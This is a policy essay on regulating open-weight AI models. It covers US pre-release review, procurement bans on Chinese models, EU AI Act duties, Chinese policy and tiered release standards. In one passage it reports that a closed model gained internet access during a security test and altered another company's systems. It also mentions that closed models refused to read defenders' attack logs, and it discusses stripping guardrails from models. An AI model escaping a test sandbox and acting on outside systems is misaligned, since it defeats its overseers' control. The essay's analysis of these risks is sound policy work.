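An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The National Security Agency leads work on a classified test of hacking ability and on the score above which a model needs review, according to Just Security. The order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this the most important clause in the text (*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). But ten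 days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. The Center for American Progress argues that this turned the voluntary review into de facto licensing.

It is unclear whether the review covers open weights. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. The best evidence is a POLITICO report, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), in which three unnamed people said the review exempts open models.

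If the US government's AI risk review does not cover open-weight models, a developer can avoid it by publishing the weights, the only form of release that cannot be reversed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which gained internet access during a security test through a testing firm's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that decision should exempt the model from the same scrutiny.

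Ending the exemption might not be enough to bring most open models under review. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of frontier models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If the review uses that test, it would miss most open models, because they usually come out a few months after closed models of similar ability. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking a browser, but by August better closed models existed. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would have covered GLM-5.3.

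The restrictions Congress has passed all concern government purchasing, as Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek, by the investment firm behind it and by companies on certain lists. Contractors may not use such AI in their Pentagon work either, though the Emerging Technology Observatory notes that the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case. Another section bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

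Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, which are trillions of numbers that no person can read.

Officials have also considered using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly requires a licence for sending American technology to a listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration held off adding these firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. A listing can slow a developer down, but Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3.

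### The House chairs' proposals

On 20 November two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says they also asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

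The chairs cite Huawei as a precedent. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect AI to be harder to remove because, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) explains in the foreword to the report, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

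The chairs make 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

None of this is law, and two bills that go in the same direction had not passed by mid-October, when Zhou (2026) described them in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. A section of the Senate's next defence bill would extend the Pentagon's ban to ten named developers and to "derivative" models, meaning those made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Training on another company's outputs may leave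 no trace in the weights, so the government would often depend on suppliers to disclose it truthfully.

These rules protect the government and its contractors from a model they run themselves, which might contain hidden behaviour or leave them dependent on a foreign supplier. As American purchasing rules, they don't affect attackers, including the one the chairs cite to support their case. That attacker breached several South Korean banks in September and October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

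It could affect defenders, though. Hugging Face's responders used GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to read their attack log. A Pentagon contractor in the same position might need a waiver, and waiting for one during a break-in would be no better than waiting for a company to approve trusted access. The FIREWALL Act at least allows exceptions for security research.

### The European Union: fewer duties, up to a point

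The EU's AI Act regulates anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Foreign developers must also appoint a European representative. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation, information and representative requirements, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

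To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes users above a certain size negotiate separate terms. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Sharma, so K3 would probably not qualify.

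The exemption also ends if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this when developers use more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The small models in Deep Ignorance, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, needed about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than one four-hundredth of the threshold. Beam, an open model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. It would cross the threshold only after about 72 trillion tokens, twice as many as Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A capable open model can therefore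 stay below the line, although the Commission may designate a model on other grounds.

Legislators ended the exemption here because openness makes a model easier to inspect but no less dangerous. They also noted in the preamble that compliance may be harder to secure once the weights are public. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, which can happen during training. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The documentation duties that the exemption would otherwise have removed also apply.

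The European Commission's voluntary code of practice uses a form of marginal risk in its rules on the theft of model weights. A developer who signs the code does not have to guard the weights of a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not propose changing these dates.

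Europe has thus enacted much of what Amodei asked for in July. It requires tests for capable models, whether open or closed, but not approval before release. Enforcement is the weak point. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which works for a hosted model but has little effect on copies already downloaded. A developer can also refuse to license a model to Europeans, as Meta did with Llama 4. Under the guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product takes on the developer's duties, even though it didn't train the model.

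### China: openness and control together

Chinese law focuses on services. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must control the chatbot's output, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules do not cover a developer who publishes weights without offering such a service in China.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this line alone, because Xi next spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability" and ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

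Openness has served China well so far. It attracts investors and engineers to startups, brings customers to Chinese cloud companies and puts pressure on American prices. It also suits developers who are short of chips, because other people supply the computers that run the model. The House chairs see a plan to create dependence, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who said the approach combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sharma also sees dependence, but on future releases and the chips and cloud services that fit them, because users can keep any model they have already downloaded.

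Observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown on open weights since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will cause one, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would use to reach people. A threat to Chinese computer systems seems more likely to prompt one. An early test came eight days after Webster's article appeared, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and the government didn't stop it. Officials either judged the risk acceptable or didn't have time to assess it. Sharma cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models.

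Such controls would work much better than an American ban on the same models. People abroad can download any published weights, so publishing them would count as exporting them, and a Chinese developer would have to keep them private from the start. That would also end the supply of new models that many American startups and some defenders now rely on.

### Whom a ban would bind

Opponents of banning an open model usually object that honest companies would obey and criminals would download it anyway. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun control, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on rented computers, and American law can apply to both.

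Restricting open weights is more like removing abuse images from the internet than controlling guns, because nobody can seize every copy of a file the way police can seize a gun. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, which removes a lot of the material but not all of it. Weights are harder to recognise because changing a single number gives the file a new exact fingerprint, and ordinary fine-tuning changes billions of them.

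Running a large model is harder to hide than copying one. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed requires about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An amateur would have to rent the chips, and a cloud company that checks its customers might notice. A criminal group can rent them abroad or use stolen accounts, and a foreign intelligence service has its own chips. Smaller models need far less equipment.

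A ban would therefore stop some amateurs and hardly any professionals. That could matter a lot for a model that helps untrained people make a biological weapon, if such a model exists. It matters much less for hacking, because professionals do most of the damage and the companies that would obey the ban include the defenders. Just Security similarly objects that export controls on open models would require developers to identify everyone who downloads one, which would end open access, and would still do little about domestic misuse.

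### Acting before release, or on the hosts

A rule has the most effect before a model's weights are published, while one company still holds the only copy. Mandatory testing at that stage could follow OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. MacCarthy mentions a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct, which a proper test would have to check.

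MacCarthy argues that open models should still be reviewed even though their safeguards can be removed, since people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This argument is weaker than it sounds because customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch and stop them, and distillation produces a different, often weaker, model. The better reason to test open models before release is that nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

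A tiered release standard would give tests consequences by tying how openly a model can be released to its results. If a model adds little to what people can already download, even after hostile fine-tuning, its developer could publish it at once. If it would help hackers a lot, the developer could first offer it to defenders through a server for a fixed period. If it would help someone cause a pandemic, the developer would have to withhold the weights or remove the dangerous knowledge. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed this pattern, but Z.ai set the timetable itself and cut it from two weeks to eleven days. A regulator could require 90 days, the usual period for fixing a reported software flaw.

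The main difficulties are deciding who sets the tiers and keeping them current. Computing power is a convenient measure, but it doesn't reflect improvements like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which came from extra training on an existing model. Under the European guidelines, an outsider who modifies a model generally counts as its new developer only after using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but someone could add a dangerous skill with less.

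These standards bind only developers within a government's reach. MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass the tests before being sold in the United States, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. Moonshot has more to lose than a developer that wants only influence or prestige, because it earns money from American customers.

Duties on hosts also cover foreign models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. A company that runs an open model for its customers is a good chokepoint because it can screen requests and close abusive accounts. A download site can remove a model that failed its tests, which makes the model harder to find. A firm that only rents out computers usually can't see what its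 customers run, and a duty to look would give it access to the confidential data that hospitals and banks chose open models to protect.

The White House once considered making American hosts liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. Liability that broad would probably lead hosts to drop the models, while requiring them to take specified precautions would leave the models available.

Public funding for open models restricts nobody. The House chairs put an American open-weight programme first among their recommendations, and in September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good, so warning companies about the risks without offering an alternative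 is unlikely to change much. Nvidia has already put about $800 million into Reflection AI, but private investors have no particular reason to pay for safety work that benefits everyone.

A government could make its grants conditional on worst-case testing before release. It could also fund a large trial of data filtering, which researchers have successfully tested only in small models. A hospital would then have a strong open model without dangerous virology knowledge, though attackers could still use a different model.
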